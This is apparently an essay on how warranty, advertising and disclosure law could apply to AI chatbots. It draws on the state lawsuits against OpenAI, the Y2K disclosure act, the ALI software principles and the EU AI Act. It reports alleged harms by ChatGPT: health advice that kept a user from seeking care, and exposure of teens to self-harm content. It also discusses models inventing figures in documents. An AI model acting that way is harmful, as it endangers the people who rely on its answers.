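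OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, and that the teenage version has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and other harmful content (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company added that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. In a longer statement, printed in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI conceded that "no system can be perfect".

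Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, and mentions no warranty claim. In September, Florida asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court in July. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) gives his account. When he had dizzy spells in 2025, GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, recommended that he stay at home and limit his movement. It also told him that tenderness in his groin was probably nothing dangerous. He was soon hospitalised with a pulmonary embolism,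 a blockage in the lungs, which doctors reportedly thought his lack of movement had probably caused. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. Both reports cover the alleged facts but not the legal claims, so it is unclear from them whether Winters pleads breach of warranty.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor, that its terms state this, and that blaming a chatbot entirely for a medical outcome is an oversimplification. The cases are all recent, and both the allegations about what ChatGPT did and OpenAI's figures about its teenage users are untested.

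### Praise, fact and promise

The law allows sellers some exaggeration. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball (1892), a company had offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed, and it later called the offer a mere puff. The English Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because a reasonable reader would take seriously the advertisement's statement that the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity.

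Florida's complaint quotes or describes many of OpenAI's marketing statements. They vary a good deal in how much they commit the company to.

| Statement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Praise | No agreed test could prove it wrong |
| The parental controls are "built with safety in mind" | Mostly praise | It describes an intention, not a result |
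| ChatGPT agent beats people by a significant margin on realistic data science tasks | Fact | Anyone with the tasks can check |
| Deep research produces "cited, structured outputs" | Fact | The report has citations or it does not |
| Users can update spreadsheets with new figures and keep the formatting | Promise | It says what the product will do in a named job |

In American sales law, either a statement of fact or a promise can create an express warranty, but praise normally cannot. This is a little unfortunate for buyers, since the remark about experts in your pocket probably did more to persuade people than the one about spreadsheets. A puffery defence could also help OpenAI against the states, because deception law makes some allowance for obvious exaggeration.

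The word "safe" is difficult to classify. It could be praise if the seller doesn't say what the product is safe from, but it becomes more definite when the seller adds detail. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT reduces teenagers' exposure to content about self-harm, a court could treat that as a factual claim that the safeguards exist and have that effect. It would be harder to read it as a guarantee that ChatGPT will never harm a teenager.

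Some advertisements show ChatGPT in use without making an explicit claim about it. In OpenAI's "Generations of Farming" campaign, as Florida describes it, a family used ChatGPT on a 2,000-acre farm to record harvests, map plantings and diagnose problems with crops. Another campaign showed a tamale business using it for computer coding, pricing and mechanical repairs. These demonstrations tell customers what the product can do, just as a shopkeeper who tries a drill on a brick wall is telling the customer that it drills brick. A farmer could fairly conclude that ChatGPT is reasonably good at identifying crop diseases, though not that it will always be right. Florida alleges that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

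### The Siri features that had not arrived

Apple's advertising for Siri, its voice assistant, raised a simpler problem. In June 2024 the company announced a more personal Siri that would draw on a user's messages and calendar. A television advertisement for the iPhone 16 showed the actor Bella Ramsey asking Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café a couple of months earlier. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisement. Buyers soon filed a class action in federal court in California, saying they had paid for features their phones did not have.

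The phone buyers had two advantages over someone complaining about ChatGPT. A phone is plainly goods, and a court can decide whether a feature has arrived without deciding how well it must work. ChatGPT already answers questions about health and homework, so the dispute is about the quality of its answers. It is much harder for a court to judge that quality against advertising that says "ask it about your crops" than to decide whether a feature is missing.

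Apple's case also shows that a footnote may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertisements for the industry, considered Apple's claim that its AI features were "available now". Apple had explained in footnotes that some would come later. The reviewers found the footnotes neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim, and recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. The same reasoning would apply to a caution that appears only after a customer has subscribed, although the recommendation was not a court ruling.

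### Can a seller make a use ordinary?

Advertising a use does not automatically make it an ordinary purpose. The American test depends on how people customarily use a product, and a company could promote its chatbot as a marriage counsellor without anyone using it that way. But successful advertising creates customs, and even before a custom forms, the advertising is good evidence of what the seller was offering. The UCC also requires merchantable goods to match any promises or statements of fact on their container or label. A chatbot has neither, although its app store page serves much the same function.

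British consumer law gives advertising a clearer role. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires courts to consider a trader's public statements about the "specific characteristics" of digital content when they decide whether its quality is satisfactory. The word "specific" excludes most puffery. A statement doesn't count if the trader publicly corrected it before the sale or if it could not have influenced the consumer.

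Coding is clearly an ordinary purpose of general-purpose models, because developers promote them for it and programmers use them for it every day. Study is nearly as clear a case. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025 and introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and its defence to the states is that most teenage users come to learn something. That is a sensible reply to the charge that ChatGPT is a dangerous friend, but it comes close to admitting that study is an ordinary purpose. It also doesn't rule out companionship, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it. If enough of them do, companionship could become an ordinary purpose even without advertising.

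Health is a harder case because it covers so many different uses. Florida alleges in its complaint that several of OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT in managing their healthcare. OpenAI could reply that it promoted ChatGPT only for uses such as explaining a blood test or preparing questions for a doctor, and not for deciding whether to go to hospital. Those uses are different, but users will not keep them separate. Someone who asks what a tender groin means usually wants to know whether to worry. A chatbot promoted for health questions should therefore at least recognise common warning signs and tell people to get help, even if nobody expects it to make a diagnosis.

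Advertising can also support the separate warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. If a farmer clicks on the farming advertisement and subscribes, OpenAI has reason to know why the farmer is buying, even if the farmer has told it nothing. Under the stricter Irish approach to the crushed stone, the farmer might still have to do something to make the purpose known, and a court could accept clicking on the advertisement as enough. A farmer who never saw the campaign would have a much weaker claim. Winters may face the same difficulty, since any marketing he relies on must have reached him before he asked ChatGPT about his symptoms in 2025.

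### Usage policies and "check important info"

A notice under ChatGPT's text box warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The notice is useful, and it defeats any claim that OpenAI promised perfection. A student who reads it and then copies a wrong date from ChatGPT into an essay has little to complain about.

The warning that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" doesn't cancel the advertised use. A court can read it together with a promise that most answers are right, as with the notice in Westlaw's research tool. The warning also doesn't identify any particular weakness. A buyer who learns that a model often misreads photographs of crops can stop using it for that job, but a general warning about mistakes would also be true of an excellent product.

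The notice also depends on users being able to check ChatGPT's answers. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A 14-year-old who asks ChatGPT for comfort has nothing to check its answer against, and a person with chest pain may have no time. Winters makes the more serious allegation that ChatGPT's answers kept him from seeking the check he needed. Similarly, a pharmacist who tells a customer not to see a doctor gets little protection from a sign that says "Consult your doctor".

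A usage policy goes further than a warning because it can forbid a use. The policy OpenAI published in October 2025 barred people from using its services to provide tailored medical or legal advice without involving a suitable professional. This rule is clear enough to a company that wants to build an automated clinic on OpenAI's model, and the company could hardly complain that the model was unfit for that use. The rule is much less clear to a man at home with dizzy spells, particularly if he has seen ChatGPT advertised as a way to manage his health.

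ChatGPT's minimum age of 13 would normally show that it is not meant for younger children, and requiring a parent's permission shows some concern for older children. But Florida alleges that the free version had no age check, and that OpenAI created parental controls in September 2025 without requiring teenagers to link their accounts to a parent's. If that is right, OpenAI was supplying the product to children its policy excluded. A restriction should count in a seller's favor if the seller states it as plainly as the advertised use and makes a real attempt to apply it, but it should count for little if customers would find it only by reading the policy.

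### How OpenAI could defend itself

OpenAI's best answer is that an advertisement for a general-purpose product shows what people can try with it and does not guarantee each result. An advertisement for a kitchen knife may show a chef boning a fish, but the knife is not defective just because a beginner ruins the fish. Nearly everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes. Fitness depends on how frequent and how serious those mistakes are, and a complaint can describe many terrible conversations without establishing either.

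Florida's evidence on health shows both the strength and the limit of this answer. The complaint cites a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, in which people who used AI to work out what was wrong with them did no better than people who didn't use it. The study also found that when the researchers gave the models the full description of a case, the models identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. Members of the public who described the same cases to the same models identified one less than 35 per cent of the time, because they left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the reply. OpenAI could fairly say that the failures weren't due to gaps in the model's medical knowledge, and that Florida was wrong to describe the AI as misdiagnosing people.

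If OpenAI promotes ChatGPT to the public for health, then the product should be able to handle symptoms as the public describes them, not only as they appear in a researcher's complete case notes. Similarly, a model meant to read documents should be able to handle untidy ones. A chatbot that can answer correctly when given all the relevant details, but doesn't ask for the ones a patient leaves out, may be unfit for patients even if it is excellent for doctors.

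The defence works better for less serious failures. A study aid can be good even if it gives some wrong answers about homework, just as a support chatbot can be fit for its purpose despite one wrong answer about sofas. But no reasonable buyer would accept a product that occasionally encourages a teenager to commit suicide in exchange for help with algebra. OpenAI could not promise that this will never happen, and under the law of sale it would not have to prove that it had been careful. A court would have to decide how rare such failures must be before a product sold for teenagers is reasonably fit for them. Neither the examples in the complaints nor OpenAI's average of under 15 minutes a day shows how often these failures happen.

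## Two earlier rules on disclosing software defects

A developer usually has better figures than anyone else on how often its model fails, because it runs the tests and keeps the results. Earlier software companies had the same advantage over their customers, and two American bodies took opposite approaches to getting them to share what they knew. In 1998 Congress protected companies that made honest statements about the Year 2000 bug. In 2009 the American Law Institute (ALI), a private law-reform organisation, proposed making companies liable for selling software with a serious known defect that they had not disclosed.

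### What the 1998 Act protected

Many older computer systems stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A hospital could repair its own systems and still be unable to pay its staff if its bank's systems failed, so it needed to know how the bank's repairs were progressing. But companies were reluctant to disclose this information. They feared lawsuits if their statements turned out to be wrong, according to *Investigating The Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Congress responded in October 1998 with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*.

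The Act covered almost any spoken or written statement by a company about whether a system or product would handle the date change, including estimates, repair timetables, test results and known problems. Anyone who sued over a false statement had to prove that it was material, and that the company had known it was false, intended to mislead or been reckless about its accuracy. The evidence had to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. A company was therefore not liable for an honest mistake, even a careless one. A company that repeated someone else's statement without knowing it was false kept its protection if it named the source or said that it had not verified the information.

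Written statements got a second protection if they concerned the company's own systems or products and carried the label "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure". In a private lawsuit, the other side could not use such a disclosure against the company to prove that its contents were true. For example, if a software company disclosed that its payroll program had miscalculated pensions in 3 of 40 tests, a customer suing over the program could not use that document to prove the fault. The court could lift the ban if the company had used the label in bad faith or to commit fraud. The customer could still use the disclosure to argue that the company had announced in advance that it would break its contract. SCL's *Year 2000 Statute in the USA* advised British businesses selling to Americans to consider adding the label.

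The Act also said that a statement about the date change did not alter an existing contract or warranty. If a company announced in March 1999 that its program would work in the new year, a customer that had bought the program in 1997 could not treat the announcement as a new warranty. By the same reasoning, a pessimistic announcement could not reduce what the company had already promised. The rule did not apply if the parties agreed otherwise in writing. It also did not cover statements made in conjunction with forming the contract, and ordinary law decided whether those became warranties. Apart from this rule and the ban on using labelled disclosures as evidence, the Act did not change contractual rights. A buyer whose contract promised a program that could handle the year 2000 therefore had a good argument that it did not need to prove anyone had lied.

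Several other limits protected buyers. The Act did not cover sellers' statements to consumers in advertisements or offers for consumer products. It protected the sales claims of companies selling tools to fix the date problem only if they warned customers that the Act might reduce their legal rights. Regulators kept their powers, and customers could still sue over the failure itself, as opposed to the company's statements about it. The Act protected only statements made by 14 July 2001.

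### Did companies disclose more?

Companies did disclose more, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the Act. In February 1999, four months after the Act passed, the Senate committee described disclosure as "poor" with few exceptions in the executive summary of its report. Companies still cited fear of litigation as a main reason for saying so little, along with fear of losing a competitive advantage.

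The SEC (1999), the US securities regulator, was more positive. In December 1998 its staff surveyed public companies' periodic reports and found that disclosure about the date change had improved significantly in every industry they reviewed, though they had some concerns about its quality. The SEC's own pressure explains this improvement much better than the Act does. The SEC had issued detailed guidance on the subject that July, and the improvement came in the categories the guidance covered. In August its chairman had also written to executives of more than 9,000 companies. The Act was only two months old at the time, and it did not protect SEC filings in lawsuits under the securities laws.

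The best evidence for the Act comes from John Koskinen, who led the federal government's preparations. In testimony printed in International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999), he said that the Act's guarantee of confidentiality had made companies much more likely to answer industry surveys candidly. Some had admitted being behind most of their peers. The senators had compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests, and Koskinen replied that if so, everyone would have reported full compliance long ago. He was not a neutral witness, since the administration had urged Congress to pass the Act. Confidential answers were also more useful to officials than to a customer who wanted to know about one supplier.

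The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), found that by the end nearly every business with a website linked to a statement about its readiness. The committee credited the Act with easing companies' worries that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law. It thought much less of what companies and governments disclosed after the date change, when they had no incentive to report failures. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

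### A warranty against known defects

The ALI's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, approved by its members in May 2009 and published in 2010, address companies that say nothing about defects in their software. The Principles cover licences, sales, leases and paid online access, so a furniture shop with a chatbot subscription would not first have to prove that it had bought goods.

Corbet (2009) quotes section 3.05(b) in *New rules for software contracts*. A seller that receives money for software promises that the software contains "no material hidden defects of which the transferor was aware" when supplying it. The seller makes this promise to everyone in the normal chain of distribution, including customers who bought from a reseller. This warranty "may not be excluded."

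The drafters, law professors Hillman and O'Rourke, explained the three conditions in *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2009). The seller must actually know of the defect at the time of the transfer, and carelessness in failing to find it is not enough. This duty is much weaker than the one in Frost, where the dairy was liable for typhoid it knew nothing about. A defect is hidden if no testing that the buyer did or should have done would reveal it. It is material if it prevents the buyer from getting substantially what it bargained for and reasonably expected. Their main example is software that the seller knows will need major workarounds and cause long periods of downtime, or will never do what the seller promised.

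The conditions leave out many ordinary problems. A seller is not liable under the section if it has received complaints but has not had a reasonable time to investigate them, or if the problem comes from a use it did not know about. It is also not liable for bugs that are harmless or that the buyer can reasonably work around.

A seller can also avoid liability by telling the buyer about the defect. The comments Corbet quotes require enough information for a reasonable buyer to understand that the defect exists and its basic nature. The seller should normally tell the buyer directly if it can, and a list of defects on its website will generally not be enough. The 1998 Act required less of sellers, since it treated a notice on a company's year 2000 website as adequate in most disputes.

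### Microsoft and the Linux Foundation object

Five days before the vote, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports the free Linux operating system, sent the ALI a joint letter asking it to delay adoption and consult more widely, according to The Register's *Linux group, Microsoft form unholy alliance against US lawyers* (2009). *Different Business Models, Common Concerns* (Gutierrez, 2009) gives Microsoft's view that some provisions did not reflect existing law and would create uncertainty for developers. The Linux Foundation (2009) predicted much unnecessary litigation and complained that the ALI had held no public review.

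The text rules out liability for defects the distributor doesn't know about, so OStatic's *ALI Asked to Reconsider Proposed Principles of Software Contracts* (2009) was mistaken in suggesting that the distributor would presumably still be liable. The section also exempts software given away free. A post by snydeq, *Examining Software Liability In the Open Source Community*, reports the letter's better objection that this exemption ignores the many ways vendors earn revenue from software. Mark Radcliffe, a lawyer interviewed by CBS News, asked what "material" and "hidden" would mean for the first version of a program, which is often rough.

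Hillman and O'Rourke replied that the section only restated the law. Sellers already have to disclose an important fact that only they know and that the buyer could not reasonably discover, and courts can treat their silence as a claim that the fact does not exist. They cited cases from California and Arizona, both about house sales. Kaner's *A first look at the proposed Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* likewise describes the section as a traditional commercial rule applied to software. The drafters answered the complaint about vagueness by pointing out that courts already decide whether a breach of contract is material.

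They also rejected the demand that sellers be able to disclaim the warranty. A buyer who reads that the seller gives no assurances about defects will understand that the usual warranties are missing, but won't learn that the seller knows the software is largely worthless. They wrote that "disclosure is the disclaimer," meaning that a seller can avoid liability by describing the defect.

The drafters had the stronger argument, but section 3.05(b) is not quite a restatement, because fraudulent concealment requires an intent to deceive and the section does not. Hillman and O'Rourke answered that a court would usually infer intent from the seller's knowledge and silence. That is probably right in a flagrant case, but it is less certain when one team at a large company knew about the defect and another made the sale. A buyer would find it easier to prove the company's knowledge than its intent.

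Corbet, who writes about Linux, thought free-software companies could probably live with the Principles' rule because they do not hide their defects. He mainly worried that a public list of bugs would not count as disclosure, and he did not think printing the whole list for each customer was a satisfactory solution.

Section 3.05(b) does not bind anyone by itself. The drafters' later overview, *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, explains that a provision becomes law only if a court adopts it in a particular case. A buyer would therefore be unwise to rely on the section alone, and should also claim fraudulent concealment if it can prove intent.

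### A model that invents figures

Suppose a developer asks its model 2,000 questions about documents of more than 200 pages, and 40 of the answers (2 per cent) contain a figure that appears nowhere in the document. A mortgage lender pays for access to the model and uses it to extract 25 figures from each of its long loan files. At that error rate, if the errors are independent, about 40 per cent of the files (1 − 0.98²⁵) will have at least one invented figure.

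Suppose first that a law like the 1998 Act covered statements about AI models. If the developer published its 2 per cent result with the right label, the lender could not use the publication to prove that the model was defective. The lender could still run its own tests. It could probably also ask the court to make the developer hand over the original test records, because the Act's ban applied only to the labelled disclosure. If the developer instead announced that the model never invents figures, its own tests would be strong evidence that it knew the statement was false, and it would lose its protection. If the developer published nothing, the law would have no effect, because the 1998 Act did not require anyone to disclose anything.

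Under section 3.05(b), the developer could be liable for its silence. The test results show what it knew when the lender subscribed, if it had already run the tests. If it ran them afterwards, the lender would have to argue that each monthly renewal was a new transfer, because the section does not cover defects the seller discovers after the transfer.

Whether the defect was hidden depends on how much testing the lender should have done. If it had tried 20 questions, it would have had a 67 per cent chance of seeing no invented figures. With 150 questions, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent. A court might expect a trial of that size from a national bank but not from a lender with six employees, so the same defect could be hidden from the small lender but not from the bank.

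The lender has a good argument that the defect is material. Two files out of five contain invented figures, so the lender has to check every figure by hand, which removes most of the reason for buying the model. Checking is a reasonable workaround, as the developer would argue, for a customer who asks about one figure a week, but not for a lender with thousands of files. The developer would have a better defence if it did not know how long the lender's files were.

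The usual terms of service would not remove this warranty, but they might still limit the damages for breaching it. The sentence Corbet quotes forbids excluding the warranty but does not mention caps on damages, whereas the drafters expressly banned such limits in their rule on disabling software remotely. The developer could therefore argue that its ordinary liability cap applies.

A general notice that the model "can make mistakes" would not be adequate disclosure, and a table deep in a model report on the developer's website probably would not be either. One sentence on the order form would be enough, such as "In our tests, 2 per cent of answers about documents over 200 pages contained an invented figure." A general-purpose model has too many weaknesses to list them all this way, but the section requires only those that would be material to the buyer, so a developer selling to a mortgage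 lender would not have to disclose that the model writes rhyming couplets badly.

The table assumes that the defect is material and hidden, and that a law like the 1998 Act covered AI models.

| What the developer does | Under the 1998 approach | Under section 3.05(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the lender about the 2 per cent rate before the sale | Lender cannot use a labelled disclosure to prove the defect | Not liable |
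| Honestly publishes a rate that is far too low | Not liable for the statement unless reckless | Not liable, because it did not know |
| Publishes a rate it knows is false | Loses its protection | Liable |
| Knows the rate and says nothing | No effect | Liable |
| Never tests long documents | No effect | Not liable |

Section 3.05(b) is the better rule for the lender because it applies to the developer most likely to cause the harm and lets the lender keep all its evidence. The 1998 approach also suits AI models less well than it suited the date change. In 1999 every customer knew to ask whether a product would work after 31 December, but the lender may never have heard that models invent figures in long documents.

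But section 3.05(b) doesn't address a developer's reasonable fear that if it warns new customers in June, those who bought the same model in January can use the warning as evidence that they received a defective product. The 1998 Act dealt with this problem, and the two rules are compatible. The law could require a developer to warn new customers about any serious defect it knows of, while barring earlier customers from using the warning itself as proof. Earlier customers would have to prove the defect with their own tests or the developer's records, but the warning would tell them what to look for.

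## How warranties would change what developers report

A developer that suspects its model invents figures can measure the rate and publish it, measure it and keep quiet, or not measure it at all. If courts treated published results as warranties, that choice would change. Reports might become more honest, because developers could owe damages if their models did worse than reported. Or they might become vaguer and rarer, because customers can't sue over results they have never seen.

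### A guarantee costs a bad product more

The optimistic prediction comes from economics. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. Suppose a document-reading tool is worth $500,000 to a buyer if it works and $100,000 if it fails. A full warranty pays the buyer the $400,000 difference after a failure. The buyer then gets $500,000 of value either way, so it will pay up to that amount without knowing how good the tool is. At that price, a seller whose tool fails 5 per cent of the time expects to pay out $20,000 and keep $480,000, while a seller whose tool fails half the time expects to pay out $200,000 and keep $300,000.

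Suppose a seller offers the tool for $420,000 with no warranty. The good seller would not do this, because it earns more by giving the warranty, but the bad seller would gain $120,000. The buyer can therefore infer that the seller is bad and refuse, since a tool that fails half the time is worth only $300,000 on average. In this model, a seller cannot fool a rational buyer by withholding a warranty, even if the seller has no competitors and no track record.

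Michael Spence linked warranties to quality in a 1977 model of a market with many sellers. As Grossman describes it, better firms offer larger warranties, and buyers judge quality by the size of the warranty. Buyers therefore have to know how warranty size relates to quality across the market. Buyers of AI models have had little chance to learn this, because nearly every developer disclaims all warranties.

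Two other assumptions of the theory fit AI badly. Grossman assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure, but the builder of a customs tool affects it with every change to the tool's prompts. A developer with a good product could still refuse a full warranty, fearing that fully protected customers would stop testing their own work. Golding's *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* points out that models like Spence's also assume that every buyer with a claim pursues it. If few do, a guarantee costs even a bad seller little and is much weaker evidence of quality.

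### Why silence can look like bad news

Grossman also explains why sellers might publish bad results without any law requiring it. Suppose a seller knows how many apples are in a closed box that could hold up to 100. The seller may stay silent but may not lie, and the buyer can easily count the apples later. If the seller claims "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If the seller claims nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

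The same reasoning applies to five developers whose models read 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of expense forms correctly. If none of them published its score, buyers might assume that each model achieved the average, 79 per cent. The best three developers would therefore gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect an average of 65 per cent from the other two, so the developer at 70 per cent would publish too. The last developer could stay silent, but buyers would infer that its score was the lowest.

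This works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. A developer that has never tested its model on expense forms has no results to report, and buyers can't easily distinguish it from one that is withholding terrible results. Warranties could make this problem worse by rewarding developers for not running a test. Grossman also assumes that all buyers want the same thing, but a missing arithmetic score matters to an accounting firm and not to a novelist.

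### When publishing a true score does not pay

The pessimistic prediction needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a developer earns $1 million from each sale of a model for reading expense forms, before it pays any claims. If it publishes no score, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning each customer. A true score of 90 per cent would raise the chance to 60 per cent, but customers could then sue if the model fell short. If *c* is the average cost of claims per sale, publishing pays when

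0.6 × ($1,000,000 − *c*) > 0.4 × $1,000,000

so *c* must be below about $333,000.

A truthful developer could easily face claims above that limit if courts read the score as a promise about each customer's own forms. Crumpled receipts can cut a model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent. If half of the customers have forms in that condition and each recovers $800,000, claims average $400,000 per sale, so the developer does better by withholding the score, even though it is accurate and useful.

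If the score is only a promise about the test, the developer can check that the model repeats its result before selling anything. The developer might still deliver the wrong version in 2 per cent of sales, which would cost an average of $16,000 per sale. This narrower promise may impress customers less, but publishing the score would be profitable even if it raised the chance of a sale only from 40 to 41 per cent.

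Suppose instead that a dishonest developer inflates its score, and that 90 per cent of its customers could prove the model does worse on the test than advertised. The table shows the developer's expected earnings from each potential customer.

| What the developer does | Average claims per sale | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | $0 | $400,000 |
| Publishes a true score, read as a promise about the customer's forms | $400,000 | $360,000 |
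| Publishes a true score, read as a promise about the test | $16,000 | $590,000 |
| Inflates its score, and every customer with a claim sues | $720,000 | $168,000 |
| Inflates its score, and a quarter of customers with a claim sue | $180,000 | $492,000 |

The last row illustrates Golding's point, because lying pays again when most customers don't sue. A liability cap of $250,000 would have much the same effect. Even if every customer with a claim sued, the cap would limit average claims to $225,000, and a developer that lied would still earn more than one that published nothing.

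The example also assumes that developers who stay silent pay no claims. If the law made them pay for serious defects they knew about, as section 3.05(b) of the software Principles would, their claims might average $150,000 per sale. A silent developer would then earn only $340,000 per potential customer, and a developer that published could bear claims of up to about $433,000 per sale before publishing became less profitable than staying silent.

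### What happened to company forecasts

Public companies make a similar choice when they decide whether to forecast profits. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave forecasts a safe harbour much like the later protection for Year 2000 statements. *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012) explains that a company is not liable for a misleading forecast if it did not actually know the forecast was false, or if the forecast was immaterial or came with suitable warnings.

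Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the Act, more of them issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among the companies most likely to face a lawsuit, and the forecasts were no less accurate than before. This suggests that fear of liability had kept companies from making honest statements.

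A later study by Joel Houston and colleagues, described in the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), found the opposite. It matched 467 companies in California and eight other western states, where a 1999 ruling had made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring, with 467 similar companies elsewhere. Before the ruling, both groups issued forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. When the Supreme Court made the standard more uniform nationwide in 2007, the western companies became more likely to issue forecasts again.

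Houston's study has the better design, because the 1995 Act applied nationwide and left no unaffected companies for comparison. But both findings could be right. The safe harbour reduced the risk of making a forecast. The 1999 ruling also reduced the risk of saying nothing, because it covered lawsuits over omitting important facts. A company that fears being sued for hiding bad news has a good reason to announce it early.

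If the same is true of AI developers, express warranties alone would discourage them from publishing, because sellers would be liable only for what they state. Combining express warranties with liability for known, hidden defects should work better. The analogy is loose because a forecast is a guess about the future, while a test score records a past result, which developers should find easier to warrant. Counting forecasts also does not show how precise they were, so these studies are weak evidence on whether warranties would make reports vaguer.

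### What AI developers disclose now

Grossman's theory, which predicts that developers would disclose nearly everything, does not describe the AI market. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators of disclosure, covering topics such as training data, test results and usage policies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

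The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but that doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution before reporting that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The number of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index also fell, from 14 to seven, which is better evidence of a decline. One company that declined told the researchers its team was too busy.

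Four of the indicators concern capabilities. To meet them, a developer must name the abilities it optimised the model for, publish test results at release, provide the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and measure how far its training data overlap with the test questions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each met only one of the four, and no company met the last. These companies have many customers, so buyers evidently do not assume the worst when a developer leaves such information out.

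The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may mean that buyers who ask for details get them. Another explanation is that the companies with the most advanced models have more secrets to protect. Wan and colleagues also found that developers usually publish test results but reveal much less about their methods. A warranty limited to the test could improve disclosure of methods, because a developer that promises a result only under certain conditions will want to state those conditions precisely.

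### When the law requires documentation

Reporting duties require developers to disclose at least some information. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), the EU AI Act's documentation rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) says the EU's AI Office could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

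The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to produce two sets of documents. One covers the model's testing and evaluation results, but developers only have to share it with authorities who request it. The other must give downstream builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

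*Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the builders' version, including the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, its acceptable use policy, the maximum size of inputs, and information about the training and testing data. The list does not include test results, so the builder of the customs tool could receive every item without learning how often the model drops digits, though it could argue that it still lacked a good understanding of the model's limitations. The accounting firm has no right to these documents if it only uses the model, because developers owe them only to businesses that build the model into their own AI systems.

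Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a developer that signs the code must give builders its documentation within 14 days of a request and keep old versions for ten years, but does not have to publish them. The old versions could be useful in a dispute over what a builder knew when it chose a model. However, *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) finds significant omissions and misstatements in the code, some of which could leave a company that relied on it in breach of the Act.

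Article 53 gives builders no compensation, so a builder that loses money still has to use contract law. But the Act should make reliance easier to prove. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that a builder may use the developer's documentation to assess risks and then to document its own product. A developer could hardly argue that a builder was unreasonable to rely on a document the law requires so that builders can understand the model.

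That might also encourage developers to write the vaguest document the Act allows. "The model may be less accurate on long documents" is true of almost every model and gives a customer little to sue over. A reporting duty therefore needs to specify which details developers must report, such as separate error rates and the test configuration used to measure them. The Commission can amend Annex XII as technology develops, so it could add these details without a new statute.

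Standard contract terms are another possibility. The Act encourages the AI Office to draft voluntary terms for contracts between builders and their suppliers, but the Office had not published any as of November 2026. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that developers should tell builders clearly whether their model suits an intended high-risk use, and under what conditions, which comes close to a written statement of fitness.

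### The Act's idea of intended purpose

The AI Act imposes stricter rules on systems meant for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Article 3 of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, technical documentation, or "promotional or sales materials and statements". A company that advertises its chatbot for ranking job applicants therefore can't easily claim that recruitment was never its purpose.

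The conclusion about the advertisement would probably be the same under the law of sale, but there, what the buyer tells the seller also counts. Under the Act's definition, a recruitment agency's explanation of its needs counts only if the provider adopts it in its own materials or statements.

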